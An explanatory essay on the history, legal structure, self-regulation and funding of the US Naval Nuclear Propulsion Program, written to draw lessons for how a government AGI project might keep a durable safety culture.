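# How the US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program kept its safety culture across administrations, and what a government AGI project could copy

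## What the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program is and how Rickover built it

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program designs, builds, operates and dismantles the nuclear reactors that drive the US Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Hyman G. Rickover, a Navy engineering officer, started it in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. The Program is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and one director heads it in both. Its Washington headquarters, Naval Reactors, directs the Program's ship crews, schools, shipyard work and laboratories and makes the major technical decisions.

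The Program reports that it has never had a reactor accident. This suggests its safety culture has lasted under fourteen presidents and eight directors, through the abolition of one parent agency, and long after Rickover left.

### Size and budget today

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program had 97 reactors in operation in December 2024, according to its newest official overview (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). The fleet then had 11 aircraft carriers, 14 ballistic-missile submarines, four guided-missile submarines and 48 attack submarines, though the overview's breakdown by class gives 49 attack submarines. At the end of 2025 there were 69 submarines and 12 carriers, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026). The twelfth carrier is presumably the *John F. Kennedy*, although the Program's present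 director, Admiral William Houston, still called it "soon-to-be-delivered" in his *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026) to a Senate subcommittee that April. The fleet's roughly eighty nuclear-powered ships make up nearly half of the Navy's major warships. Reactors outnumber ships because each Nimitz-class carrier has two and the Program keeps several more for training.

The research happens at four sites that the government owns and a contractor runs. Two of them, Bettis in Pittsburgh and Knolls in Schenectady, New York, together employ nearly 8,000 people. Staff at the third, also in New York State, operate a full propulsion plant on land for tests and training, and staff at the fourth, in Idaho, examine used fuel. Six shipyards, with about 70,000 workers in total, build and overhaul the ships.

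The Program says only that its headquarters staff is small, but a joint NASA and Navy report put it at about 380 people in 2003, when the Program had 103 reactors and its two main laboratories employed about 5,500. The laboratories have grown a good deal since then, while the number of reactors has fallen slightly. Even if headquarters has grown too, a staff in the hundreds sets the technical requirements for an enterprise that employs tens of thousands.

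The Department of Energy and the Navy both fund the program. Energy's share goes through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the department that houses Naval Reactors. Congress provided $1.946 billion for fiscal year 2025, and the administration requested $2.346 billion for 2026, according to the NNSA's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025). Congress provided about $2.1 billion for 2026, and the administration has requested about $2.4 billion for 2027, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026). These sums exclude the Navy's spending on ships and some of the propulsion equipment. On the new Columbia-class submarine, for example, the Energy Department paid to develop the reactor plant and the Navy is paying for the electric drive.

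Engineers count operating experience in reactor-years, each equal to one reactor in service for one year. The overview's 2020 edition, which the Department of Energy (2021) posted, gave 98 reactors and over 7,100 reactor-years; the 2025 edition gave over 7,600 reactor-years. A fleet of just under a hundred reactors should add about 500 in five years, which matches the difference. The unit measures exposure only roughly, because a reactor at a pier counts for as much as one driving a submarine at full speed. The Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversees Navy shipbuilding and repair, put the total over 75 years at 273 reactor plants and 33 reactor core designs. That averages about 27 years of service per plant so far.

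### How a reactor drives a ship, and how it could fail

A reactor on a warship does the work of a boiler. Uranium atoms split in the reactor core and give off heat, which is carried away by water flowing past the fuel. The water is kept under enough pressure that it doesn't boil, so engineers call the machine a pressurized-water reactor. The hot water travels through a sealed circuit, the primary system, to a steam generator. There its heat passes through metal into the water of a separate circuit, the secondary system, which is at lower pressure and boils. The steam spins turbines that turn the propellers and make the ship's electricity, then condenses and is pumped back to the steam generator. The water in the two circuits never mixes, so the radioactive matter in the primary system stays out of the turbines.

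None of these steps needs air. A diesel-electric submarine has to surface, or at least raise a breathing tube, whenever its batteries run down, and an enemy can find it on the surface. A nuclear submarine can stay submerged until its food runs out.

A reactor accident here means damage to the core from overheating, which may release radioactive material. It can result from overpower, in which the rate of fission climbs until the fuel makes heat faster than the water can remove it, perhaps because someone withdraws the control rods too far or too fast. It can also result from a loss of cooling, when a pipe breaks or the pumps stop. The crew can then shut down the reactor and stop fission within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat, at first several percent of what the reactor makes at full power. If that heat is not removed, the fuel can melt.

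Naval designers work against both dangers. The water in the core also slows down the neutrons that keep fission going, so when the water heats up and becomes less dense, fission decreases without anyone touching a control. For reasons like this, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes its reactors as inherently stable, able to handle changes in power without immediate action by the operators. The fuel elements hold the products of fission inside them even under battle shock. Unlike civilian power stations, naval reactors must also meet limits on noise, change power often and rapidly, and be run by a crew with no scientists or design engineers aboard.

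That crew is the most important difference. Everyone aboard a 377-foot Virginia-class submarine eats and sleeps in the same hull as the core, cannot leave, and depends on the reactor for air, water, heat and movement. When a civilian plant shuts down, its owner loses money, but a submarine that loses its reactor under the Arctic ice or near an enemy may lose everyone aboard. A reactor accident would also threaten the Navy's access to the more than 150 foreign and dependent ports that now admit its nuclear ships. So even without regulation, an admiral who cares only about fighting power has strong reasons to want a safe reactor.

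This match between safety and the military mission is probably the Program's greatest natural advantage, but it is not enough by itself. Soviet submariners also lived beside their reactors, and in 1961 a loss of cooling aboard K-19 killed several of its crew.

### From Oak Ridge to Shippingport

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, and gave it sole responsibility for developing atomic energy, so the Navy could not build a reactor without it. That year the Navy sent Rickover, then a captain, and a few other officers and civilians to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn how reactors worked. The United States had only three reactors that made material for bombs and a handful of small research reactors, and none of them produced power in a usable form.

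A submarine officer who helped Rickover in those years recalled in the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) that the Navy of 1947 was putting most of its research effort into getting nuclear weapons onto aircraft carriers, because it feared that the Air Force would take over all strategic missions. The officer's superiors warned him that too much interest in Rickover would hurt his career. Rickover bypassed some of his own immediate superiors and got a supporting directive from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Chief of Naval Operations.

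On 4 August 1948 the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch inside its Bureau of Ships, the office responsible for ship design, and put Rickover in charge of the branch. Early in 1949 he also took a post in the AEC's reactor division. He filled his staff with people from the Oak Ridge group, engineers he knew from earlier Navy service and new graduates. Private companies ran the laboratories and factories under close supervision. Westinghouse worked on the pressurized-water design at Bettis, while General Electric worked at Knolls on a reactor cooled by liquid metal instead of water.

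The schedule was fast. In August 1949 the Chief of Naval Operations set January 1955 as the date for a nuclear submarine to be ready for sea. Westinghouse built a full-size prototype in the Idaho desert, inside a section of submarine hull in a tank of 300,000 gallons of water. The prototype first sustained a chain reaction in March 1953, and that June it ran at full power for 96 hours, long enough to simulate a submerged crossing of the Atlantic. President Truman had laid the keel of the submarine itself, USS *Nautilus*, in June 1952, before the prototype had run. The *Nautilus* put to sea on 17 January 1955, as scheduled. In February it travelled 1,300 miles under water in 84 hours, ten times as far as any submarine had gone submerged before.

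General Electric's liquid-metal reactor went to sea in 1957 in a second submarine, USS *Seawolf*, and ran satisfactorily for almost two years. Rickover still had it replaced because experience favored pressurized water for warships, which every later US nuclear warship has used. Pursuing two designs cost more, but it let the Navy choose between reactors that had both worked at sea.

President Eisenhower also gave the Program a civilian project. The Program and the Duquesne Light Company developed the Shippingport Atomic Power Station in Pennsylvania, which began operating in 1957 as the world's first full-scale nuclear plant built only to make electricity. Most commercial nuclear stations since then have used the same basic type of reactor.

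Rickover was cautious in these years partly to protect himself. According to the foreword to Duncan, he knew that an accident of a kind common in coal mining or aviation would give his enemies an excuse to get rid of him and would set the whole project back badly. He inspected constantly. He kept his own representatives in shipyards and factories, who sent him weekly reports that nobody else read, and he ordered finished installations torn out on the mere suspicion of a fault.

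He was also, by most accounts, a bully. Brandon Williams, the present head of NNSA and a former submarine officer, counts Rickover among his heroes, but his *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2026) called him "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry". Congress admired him, and he stayed in charge until 1982. Anyone who wants to copy the Program has to ask whether the bullying helped make it work.

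### What safety culture means

Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that shape how an organization's people treat risk when no rule or inspector forces them to be careful. An organization can have excellent rules and a poor safety culture. Nobody can observe the culture directly, but an outsider can look at whether people report their own mistakes before anyone else finds them, whether a junior operator will stop a job that looks wrong, and how the supervisor reacts. An outsider can also look at whether managers spend time and money redoing work that was probably fine, and whether the organization holds itself to tighter limits than the law requires, even after the people who chose those limits have left.

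Official statements of values are weak evidence here. Mueller and colleagues list the Program's core values, among them "Technical excellence, always" and "Integrity in all circumstances", but any organization could print the same words. Their figures on radiation limits are more useful. In 1967 the Program adopted a limit of 5 rem a year for its workers (the rem is a unit of radiation dose), and the general federal limit came down to that level only in 1994. The Program also had a limit of 3 rem in any three months. The national advisory body on radiation protection stopped recommending a quarterly limit in 1987, but the Program kept its own until 2022, under five more directors. Nobody in the Program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The Program's own staff compile those doses, so they call for some care, but keeping a rule for 35 years without outside pressure is a real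 sign of habit.

When someone asked Rickover why he was so obsessed with safety, he said that he loved his son and wanted everything he made to be safe enough for his son to operate.

### The question for a government AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. A government AGI project is an existing or proposed effort to build AGI that a state runs or directs. Like Rickover's office in 1949, such a project would develop a new and hazardous technology, rely on private contractors for much of the work, and face strong pressure to finish before a rival. Which parts of the Program could a government AGI project adopt, and would those parts keep people careful when presidents and directors change?

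Hewlett and Duncan (1974), in *Nuclear Navy*, wanted to know whether Rickover had a "magic formula" for developing reactors that others could use. They expected this to be difficult because neither Rickover nor his staff could say what the formula was. Hewlett and Duncan worked for the AEC, and Rickover had first proposed the book, but they insisted on seeing all the records and limited his review to facts and classified information. Their history stops in 1962, with Rickover still in charge, so it leaves open whether his methods would work without him. Seven directors have run the Program since he left, so we can now ask how much of the formula depended on Rickover himself, and how much was law, procedure and training that somebody else could take over.

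## One director in two departments

The AEC controlled all atomic work by law, so Rickover needed a post there as well as in the Navy. In a March 1954 speech, he told students at the Naval Postgraduate School that this had been obvious to him from the start, and that getting the AEC post had taken about a year of "politicking". By the time of the speech, his officers, engineers and clerks worked for either agency as the job required, and he mixed the two agencies' money in the same way. As far as he knew, no single group had held direct authority in both a military and a civilian agency before. Yang published the speech, from the Naval Academy's archives, in *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship*.

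### How Rickover got the second post

In 1948 the AEC wanted its own Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, to lead reactor work, and Argonne's director wanted more research before industry took over. The Navy wanted industrial contractors at once. Rickover had no standing in the AEC yet, so he sought commitments from the companies. Before a meeting with the AEC's general manager on 25 August, he got General Electric to state in writing that it was "willing and anxious" to build a naval reactor. Westinghouse promised to set up a separate department for the work and send six of its best engineers for training. Within a week the AEC accepted the Navy's position. When Westinghouse then had only two engineers ready to send, Rickover told the company that he had used its promise to persuade the AEC to accept the contract, and Westinghouse agreed that it could not back out.

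The AEC still had to find someone to head its new reactor division, which would include Rickover's group. Vice Admiral Earle Mills, the chief of the Bureau of Ships and Rickover's superior in the Navy, suggested the physicist Lawrence Hafstad, who got the job in January 1949 and became Rickover's boss in the AEC.

From then on neither agency could easily act on naval reactors without Rickover knowing. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he could write a letter for Hafstad to sign, asking the Navy to do something, and then draft the Navy's approval for Mills to sign. Time's *The Man in Tempo 3* reported that Admiral Nimitz had earlier signed a letter to the Secretary of the Navy that Rickover had prepared. The signatures were never automatic, and some took weeks of persuasion. Rickover's demands made it harder for Hafstad to supply his other reactor projects with scarce materials and people.

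### The fight over who would train the crews

Rickover used both posts in a dispute with the submarine force over who would choose and train the nuclear crews. The Bureau of Naval Personnel assigned officers to ships, and the men at its submarine desk usually came from the Atlantic submarine command, which also ran the submarine school at New London, Connecticut. As an engineering specialist, Rickover could not command a ship, and many submariners thought he had no right to interfere with assignments.

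But the law also made the AEC responsible for protecting the public from atomic hazards, and Rickover was the AEC official in charge of naval reactors. When the Navy needed officers for the *Nautilus*, he asked the submarine desk for a list of names to pick from. Vice Admiral James Holloway, the chief of naval personnel, worked out a compromise that let Rickover interview the candidates and recommend some of them, while Holloway made the final choice. Rickover rejected the first few men and later accepted them, perhaps to show that he could turn candidates down.

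In the summer of 1954 the future captain of the *Seawolf* told Rickover that the New London school was preparing its own course in nuclear power. If the Atlantic command ran all the training, Rickover would lose his say over how operators learned. Two days later he sent an assistant to New London, where officials from several Navy offices drafted a different plan. The Chief of Naval Operations would ask the Bureau of Naval Personnel to take over the training that the AEC had been providing. New London would teach the basic science, but under the personnel bureau instead of the Atlantic command. Students would then spend six months at the land-based prototype reactors under the AEC's technical control, which Rickover exercised.

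The Atlantic command's own proposal reached Washington several weeks later. It kept all the training at New London and called for $600,000 in buildings and $2 million in simulators. Rickover could answer that the AEC's prototypes already existed, and the final agreement that November left the simulators out. His AEC post had given him a claim on the Navy's officers, and a formal Navy request had then given the AEC's reactors a role in training them. Some officers believed he was using safety to gain personal power. He did gain power, but he also had a sound reason to want operators to learn on a real reactor.

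### What each department must give the director

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, the day after Rickover retired, and Congress later put it into law. Section 1 defines a single integrated program that two units carry out, one in the Department of Energy and one in the Navy, and section 2 requires the same person to head both (Reagan Library, 1982).

Sections 5, 7 and 8 list the responsibilities that the two Secretaries must assign to the director, and the lists are nearly identical. Both cover the whole life of a propulsion plant: research, design, purchase, construction, inspection, testing, operating procedures, maintenance, refueling and final disposal. They also cover reactor safety and radiation control, including the power to write and enforce the standards that protect crews, workers, the public and the environment. In both departments the director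 oversees training, helps to select the people who run the plants, and must agree to their assignments. The director is also responsible for security, transport of nuclear material, purchasing and budgeting. Because the lists overlap so closely, neither department can claim that a task is somebody else's.

The two sides of the office differ mainly in what they own and in how the director reports.

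| | Department of Energy | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities and schools | Bettis and Knolls laboratories, the Idaho site for used fuel, the prototype reactors | The Nuclear Power Schools |
| Reporting line in the order | To the Secretary of Energy, through the assistant secretary for nuclear energy | Straight to the Chief of Naval Operations |
| Guaranteed direct access | The Secretary of Energy, other senior officials, and everyone who runs or maintains the plants | The Secretary of the Navy, other senior officials, and everyone who runs or maintains the plants |

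Direct access probably matters more than the reporting line, at least in the Energy Department. The order made the director only a deputy assistant secretary there, and an official of that rank would normally wait for a superior to pass a problem up. Sections 6 and 9 let the director take a problem directly to either Secretary, or bypass managers and talk to a shipyard supervisor or a reactor operator.

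The office's parent organizations have changed many times. An alumni association's *History of Naval Reactors* traces the civilian side from the AEC to a short-lived energy research agency in 1975, then to the Department of Energy in 1977 and the NNSA in 2000, where the director is now a deputy administrator. On the Navy side, the office has had five different code numbers. Its seat on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations dates only from 1982, so Rickover never held it. The Navy side also belongs to the Naval Sea Systems Command, which in 2026 is moving about 70 percent of its functions and workforce to new purchasing organizations. The Navy has not yet said publicly how this will affect Naval Reactors. The order should protect the director's line to the Chief of Naval Operations, but the change could still disrupt the offices that the director's staff work with every day.

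### Two budgets

In the first years the AEC provided nearly all the money, and Rickover told the students in 1954 that this was extremely fortunate. A Navy request had to pass through about three Defense Department offices, any of which could cut or refuse it, before it reached the White House's Bureau of the Budget. An AEC request went to the five commissioners and then straight to the Bureau. By 1954 the AEC was paying about 75 percent of research and development costs and the Navy about 25 percent.

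Rickover said another advantage of this arrangement was that when one agency's rules forbade a piece of work, the other's generally allowed it. That saved time, but agencies often have good reasons for their spending rules, and an office that can always choose the looser set escapes some control. The arrangement worked partly because the budget office and the congressional committees knew about it and approved.

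The director still asks for money in both capacities. When Houston presented the 2026 request for Naval Reactors to a Senate subcommittee in May 2025, he appeared as an Energy Department official. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* divides its funds for the Program into separate lines, such as $96.8 million in 2026 for operating and maintaining research reactor facilities. The Navy's funds are in the defense budget, along with the money for ships. Either department's funds for the Program can be lost to that department's other needs. The Department of Energy (2025) noted a mandated transfer of $92.8 million in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 from the Program's account to another Energy office, which runs a test reactor in Idaho. But a cut in one department does not automatically bring a cut in the other.

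### What the joint office prevents

The Navy is the Program's customer, and under pressure it may want to run a reactor harder than the designers would like. The early rules did little to prevent this. In February 1954 the AEC accepted Rickover's proposal that its responsibility end when it handed over a reactor plant. After that, the Navy set its own safety standards, and the AEC would evaluate them only if the Navy asked. In practice, Rickover's office prescribed the operating limits for the *Nautilus* at each step of its trials. In 1958 Admiral Arleigh Burke, then Chief of Naval Operations, issued a directive written by Rickover's staff to ensure that the Navy complied with AEC safety requirements. Both agencies accepted it with reservations. Naval officers worried about their freedom of command, and Rickover kept asking whether the AEC could meet its legal duties under these terms.

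The 1982 order settled most of this by giving the director authority over reactor safety in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. An admiral who wants to exceed a reactor's limits now has to overcome a director who also holds that authority in a department no admiral commands. Fleet commanders still decide where the ships go and what they do there.

The joint office also keeps designers informed about how their machines behave. A history from the Naval Submarine League describes the early office's work as a "seamless web" running from research through construction to operation and maintenance. While the *Nautilus* was being built, a board with one member each from Rickover's office, Westinghouse and the shipbuilder, Electric Boat, met every two weeks to consider changes suggested by experience with the Idaho prototype. The board made final decisions the same day. If separate agencies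 had owned the prototype and the submarine, each change would probably have needed a negotiation.

### The Program as its own regulator

The drawback of the arrangement is that the regulator and the people it regulates work for the same director. Naval Reactors approves the designs, pays for much of the work, and writes the operating procedures. It also writes and enforces the safety rules. Much of the public evidence comes from Naval Reactors too, including the radiation report by Mueller and colleagues, which Houston approved. The program has also published its own environmental reports every year since the 1960s (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

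Outsiders do examine new reactors. The AEC had a panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In July 1953 Rickover devised a procedure that let the committee judge the *Nautilus* in stages: first operation at the dock, full power at the dock, sea trials, service with the fleet, and refueling. The committee could wait to give its opinion on each stage until the crew had some experience with the previous one. In 1957 it approved the plans for the *Seawolf*, largely because of Rickover's strict testing procedures, and urged the Navy to write rules for entering crowded ports. Burke's 1958 directive contained such rules. The committee could not give the Navy orders but still changed what it did, though it helped that Rickover wanted the same thing.

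The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed civilian reactors since 1975, now houses that committee, and both review the safety analyses of new naval designs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also examines the Program. The NRC does not license naval reactors, and neither agency can order one to shut down. Congress also excluded the Program from the jurisdiction of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's other defense nuclear sites. The NRC is taking on a similar role in some other government projects. Guidance it released in January 2026 lets its staff observe, ask questions and submit comments while the Energy and Defense departments review new reactor designs (Camacho 2026, *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*).

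People who favor an independent regulator can point to the AEC, which both promoted and regulated civilian reactors. In the 1950s the advisory committee warned that there was not enough information to be sure a reactor planned for Monroe County, Michigan, could run safely (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The AEC let construction go ahead anyway, and in 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted. Congress abolished the AEC in the 1970s, largely because of this conflict of duties. It gave licensing to the NRC and left Naval Reactors with the agency that developed reactors.

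The advisory committee also objected to the armed services supervising themselves. In a June 1966 letter to the AEC's chairman, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps, it complained that the AEC's regulatory staff did not routinely get operating reports on all Army and Air Force reactors. It called the Defense Department's nuclear safety groups essentially "in-house" reviewers. That description also fits Naval Reactors, although the complaint was about the other services.

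Thomas Beckett, the Program's deputy director, and Storm Kauffman, who was in charge of reactor safety and analysis, gave its reply at a 2003 hearing of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Department of Energy keeps the transcript. They argued that safety depends on clear and total responsibility. The laboratories and shipyards should work as if headquarters weren't watching, but headquarters never hands the responsibility over to them. Headquarters can supervise them only if its engineers know as much as theirs do, and writing the rules helps its engineers keep that knowledge. The staff start from public standards, including the NRC's, and adapt them to warships. When they looked at ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management, they added requirements of their own.

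The engineers who write the requirements also enforce them by auditing the sites, so they find out which of their rules work. Naval Reactors' representative at a site can stop a job, and if a representative has a training reactor shut down, only the director can approve restarting it. Kauffman said this happened very rarely because the sites usually stopped work first.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants another agency to write the rules. That agency would need engineers who could argue as equals with those at Bettis and Knolls, and many of them would probably come from the Program. Kauffman mentioned that some past and present members of the safety board and its technical staff had. But this isn't an argument against giving an outside body a veto. The NRC's reviewers already read the analyses of new designs, and Congress could let them reject a design without moving any engineering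 out of the Program. A government AGI project could likewise copy the joint office and still give someone outside it a veto.

Most of the Program has a regulator above it, since the laboratories, shipyards and crews all answer to Naval Reactors for safety. Naval Reactors headquarters does not. Rickover claimed to enjoy technical argument, but according to the foreword to Duncan, there was only one ultimate authority, and people who were slow to recognize this tended to lose their jobs. Naval Reactors has a reactor safety section that can argue against the other engineers, but its head also works for the director.

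## The law behind the Program and what politicians can still change

No regulator oversees Naval Reactors headquarters, but politicians have considerable power over it. Congress sets its budget, the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy outrank the director, and any new president might prefer a different arrangement. For the Program's first 33 years, the law did little to stop politicians from breaking it up. Rickover relied on friends in Congress to protect it, and the Program gained legal protection only after he left.

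### Rickover's friends in Congress

Many of these friends sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, with members from both houses, to oversee the AEC. Rickover could deal with the committee as an AEC official, while most Navy captains had to leave Congress to their superiors. According to the foreword to Duncan, Congress was the real source of his power, and he always showed its members a deference that the Navy and industry never saw.

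Rickover needed them in 1953, two years before the *Nautilus* went to sea, when his fellow engineering officers tried to force him out by denying him promotion. A captain who was not promoted had to retire after thirty years of service, and only about 5 percent of captains could become admirals. But the Senate has to confirm promotions, and this time it held up the Navy's list of new admirals, which it usually approved quickly. Senator Henry Jackson, who had served on the Joint Committee as a member of the House, was among those who took up Rickover's case, and the press was outraged too. Because the Senate was holding up everyone on the list, Secretary of the Navy Robert Anderson ordered a special selection board to meet, and it chose Rickover.

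The submarine officer who wrote the foreword admired Rickover but described this as a violation of the Navy's promotion system. He knew of no other case in which outside pressure had saved an officer from that kind of forced retirement. But Congress had a good reason to step in. The Navy moves its officers to new posts every few years, and many people in Congress and the press doubted that it could keep up Rickover's pace of engineering if it replaced him too. In the 1954 speech that Yang published, Rickover said it was futile to expect someone to contribute anything to a highly technical project if they took it over and left after two or three years. He kept his own project officers for four, five or seven years.

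Rickover could not pass this protection on to a successor. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, and the members who had backed him for decades had no obligation to support whoever came next.

### From an order to a statute

Reagan's 1982 order put the arrangement in writing, but a president can normally revoke an earlier president's order by signing a new one. In October 1984 Congress prevented that with one sentence in a defense act: the order's provisions "shall remain in force until changed by law". Congress has since moved the sentence twice.

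| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 1982 | Executive Order 12344 | Reagan set out the joint office and the director's powers |
| 19 October 1984 | Public Law 98-525, section 1634 | Congress kept the order's provisions in force "until changed by law" |
| 5 October 1999 | Public Law 106-65, title XXXII | Congress put the Energy side of the office into the new NNSA and kept the rest of the order in force |
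| 24 November 2003 | Public Law 108-136 | Congress moved the 1984 sentence into the Atomic Energy Defense Act |
| 18 December 2025 | Public Law 119-60, section 3111 | Congress moved the sentence again, to 10 U.S.C. 6102 |

The 1999 act was the biggest test, because Congress was reorganizing the whole nuclear weapons side of the Energy Department. The director now reports to the Secretary of Energy through the NNSA's head instead of through the assistant secretary named in the order, but still has direct access to the Secretary. The relevant section, in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*, also keeps the order in force "notwithstanding" the rest of the NNSA's governing chapter. So if another rule in that chapter conflicts with the order, the order should take precedence.

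U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved the Atomic Energy Defense Act into title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces. It repealed the old section, 50 U.S.C. 2511, but the same part of the act put the sentence back word for word. A comparison of Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) with the older text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, confirms this. Anyone who looks up only the old section could wrongly conclude that the protection has ended.

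### What "until changed by law" does

President Clinton's 1995 order on classified information is an example of an unprotected order. Congress had mentioned it in a statute but had not required anyone to keep it in force, and President Obama revoked it in 2009 with an order of his own. Five years later, Congress had to update the statute to include Obama's order.

If a president revoked Executive Order 12344 in the same way, a statute would still require the two Secretaries to follow its provisions. "By law" here almost certainly means an act of Congress. A president who wanted to split the Navy and Energy posts between two people would need majorities in both houses. If Congress wanted the change and the president vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

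The sentence also prevents presidents from improving the arrangement without Congress. Changing the director's reporting line in 1999 took an act of Congress, and the text of the order still contains the old one.

This protection has limits. If a president ignored the order, it's not obvious who could sue. A president might also argue that Congress cannot dictate how the Navy organizes itself, since Reagan issued the order partly as Commander in Chief. No president appears to have tried either course. Congress could also repeal the protection easily if it had the votes. It passes a defense authorization act nearly every year, and one line in it could delete the sentence, although Congress would also have to repeal the 1999 provision.

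### What the order left out

Reagan's stated purpose, in the text at the Reagan Library, was "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices developed for this Program in the past". He kept one director over both offices so that their work "may continue in practice under common management". He was writing down how a working organization already ran, after its engineers had formed their habits.

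Very few of those habits are in the order. Its ten sections make the director responsible for safety standards but set none. They include no radiation limit and don't require anyone to tear out suspect work or send weekly reports to headquarters. A director could drop most of these practices without breaking the law. In 2022 the Program dropped its quarterly radiation limit without needing Congress to change the order. So the law protects the director's power to insist on careful work but cannot make a director use it. A new agency that copied the order word for word would get the same authority but would have no established practices to preserve.

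### Money

Rickover told his 1954 audience that anyone who wanted to get something done in government first needed a "hunting license", meaning a document authorizing the work, and then a gun, meaning money. Licenses were not too difficult to obtain, he said, but "without money nothing but good will can be obtained". Executive Order 12344 is the Program's license, and no president can revoke it alone, but Congress still decides every year how much money the Program gets.

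The Program sometimes loses money through government-wide rules, such as the spending caps in the Budget Control Act of 2011. Donald (2012), then the director, told a Senate committee that the caps were delaying some of the administration's nuclear plans. Of Naval Reactors' three new projects, only the refueling of a training reactor in New York State was still on its original schedule. The other two were a reactor for the next ballistic-missile submarine and a new building for used fuel.

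In fiscal year 2014 Congress gave Naval Reactors $151 million, or about 12 percent, less than it had asked for. In *Statement of Admiral John M. Richardson* (2014), the Program's director said he would have to shut down one of the two training reactors in New York State in early 2015 because there was not enough money to maintain it. As a result, 450 of the more than 3,000 sailors the Program trained each year would go untrained. He said he had also cancelled the purchase of a high-performance computer, which would delay the manufacture of reactor cores by at least six months.

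Congress had again provided no money to start designing the new used-fuel building in Idaho. The existing one was more than 55 years old, with leaking pool walls and cracked floors, and the 2014 cut also reduced its maintenance. Because the replacement was two years late, the Navy would have to spend $200 million on extra shipping containers to store fuel from aircraft carriers, more than Congress had cut from the whole program that year.

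Richardson's plan to stop a reactor he couldn't maintain properly is encouraging, because a less careful manager might have kept running it. Congress can withhold money, but it has given the director authority over safety, which he could use to shut a plant down. However, Richardson was asking for a 26 percent budget increase at the time, and agency heads who want more money have good reason to choose cuts that Congress will notice, such as a shortfall of 450 sailors.

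That July, after a House committee proposed giving the Program $162 million less than its 2015 request, Richardson and the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Jonathan Greenert, wrote to Congress. According to The Maritime Executive's *Not Enough Money Spent on Nuclear Fleet* (2014), they warned that persistent cuts had left Naval Reactors "unable to provide for a safe and reliable nuclear fleet". Greenert's spokesman then said that the fleet was operating safely and reliably. The two statements are consistent only if the admirals were worried about the years ahead. The admirals said the shortfalls had delayed buildings, effectively halted research and put off buying equipment for problems that might arise in the fleet.

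The House committee also had a case, since its proposal was still about 11 percent more than Congress had provided the year before. The committee thought the large yearly increases in the Program's plans were unrealistic, and it told Naval Reactors to work out how it would manage with less. Congress ultimately provided enough for the used-fuel project to go ahead, as Richardson acknowledged in his next budget statement. By 2026 the Program's budget had nearly doubled from its 2014 level, without adjusting for inflation, so the plans were more realistic than the committee had thought. But Congress still provided roughly a tenth less than the administration had requested for 2026.

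These cuts mostly affect training, research and old buildings, while the ships keep sailing. That is probably the right order to cut in, but it means the damage would take years to show up in the safety record.

The Program also depends on Congress for money, and Congress no longer has a Joint Committee. In 2014 the two admirals had to address their letter to the leaders of four committees and two subcommittees. Few of those leaders could have spent as much time on reactors as Rickover's old allies had.

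### What the Secretaries decide

The two Secretaries must give the director the responsibilities in the order, but they decide what priority those responsibilities get within their departments. They help settle the budget request before it goes to Congress, and they can add work. The director's duties in the Energy Department include any civilian power reactor programs that the Secretary assigns, and a civilian assignment led to Shippingport. A Secretary who gave Naval Reactors several new reactors to develop, with the same staff and the same submarine deadlines, would not obviously violate the order. The director could object in person to either Secretary and refuse to approve an unsafe plant, but neither power would provide more engineers.

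### The federal staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the new Trump administration froze federal hiring and offered employees deferred resignation, which let them keep their pay until 30 September if they agreed to leave. About 154,000 people left this way, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* (2026). These measures applied to the Program's civil servants at headquarters and to workers at the four shipyards the Navy owns, but not to most of the Program's workers, who are employed by contractors.

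On the Energy side, the engineers at headquarters were largely exempt from the resignation offer. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, NNSA (2025) reported that it had requested and received exemptions for 122 nuclear engineers and program managers in Naval Reactors, 374 agents who transport nuclear weapons, and seven leaders of emergency teams. The NNSA could not turn down individual applicants, so without the exemption any of the 122 Naval Reactors staff could have taken the offer.

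On 13 February the NNSA dismissed employees who were still on probation, most of whom were in their first year or two and had few job protections. Officials told the Associated Press that up to 350 people had lost their jobs, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires and then tries to rehire nuclear weapons workers*. The NNSA's letter gives a figure of 177 termination notices, 150 of which the agency withdrew after an outcry. Its list of the 27 dismissals that stood includes nobody from Naval Reactors.

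It's less clear whether anyone at Naval Reactors received a notice and then got the job back. The NNSA started with a list of about 300 probationary employees across all its offices. A person familiar with the firings told CNN (2025) that only the Office of Secure Transportation was exempt, which would mean Naval Reactors wasn't. But two of the 27 people on the NNSA's final list worked in secure transportation, so CNN's source was at least partly wrong.

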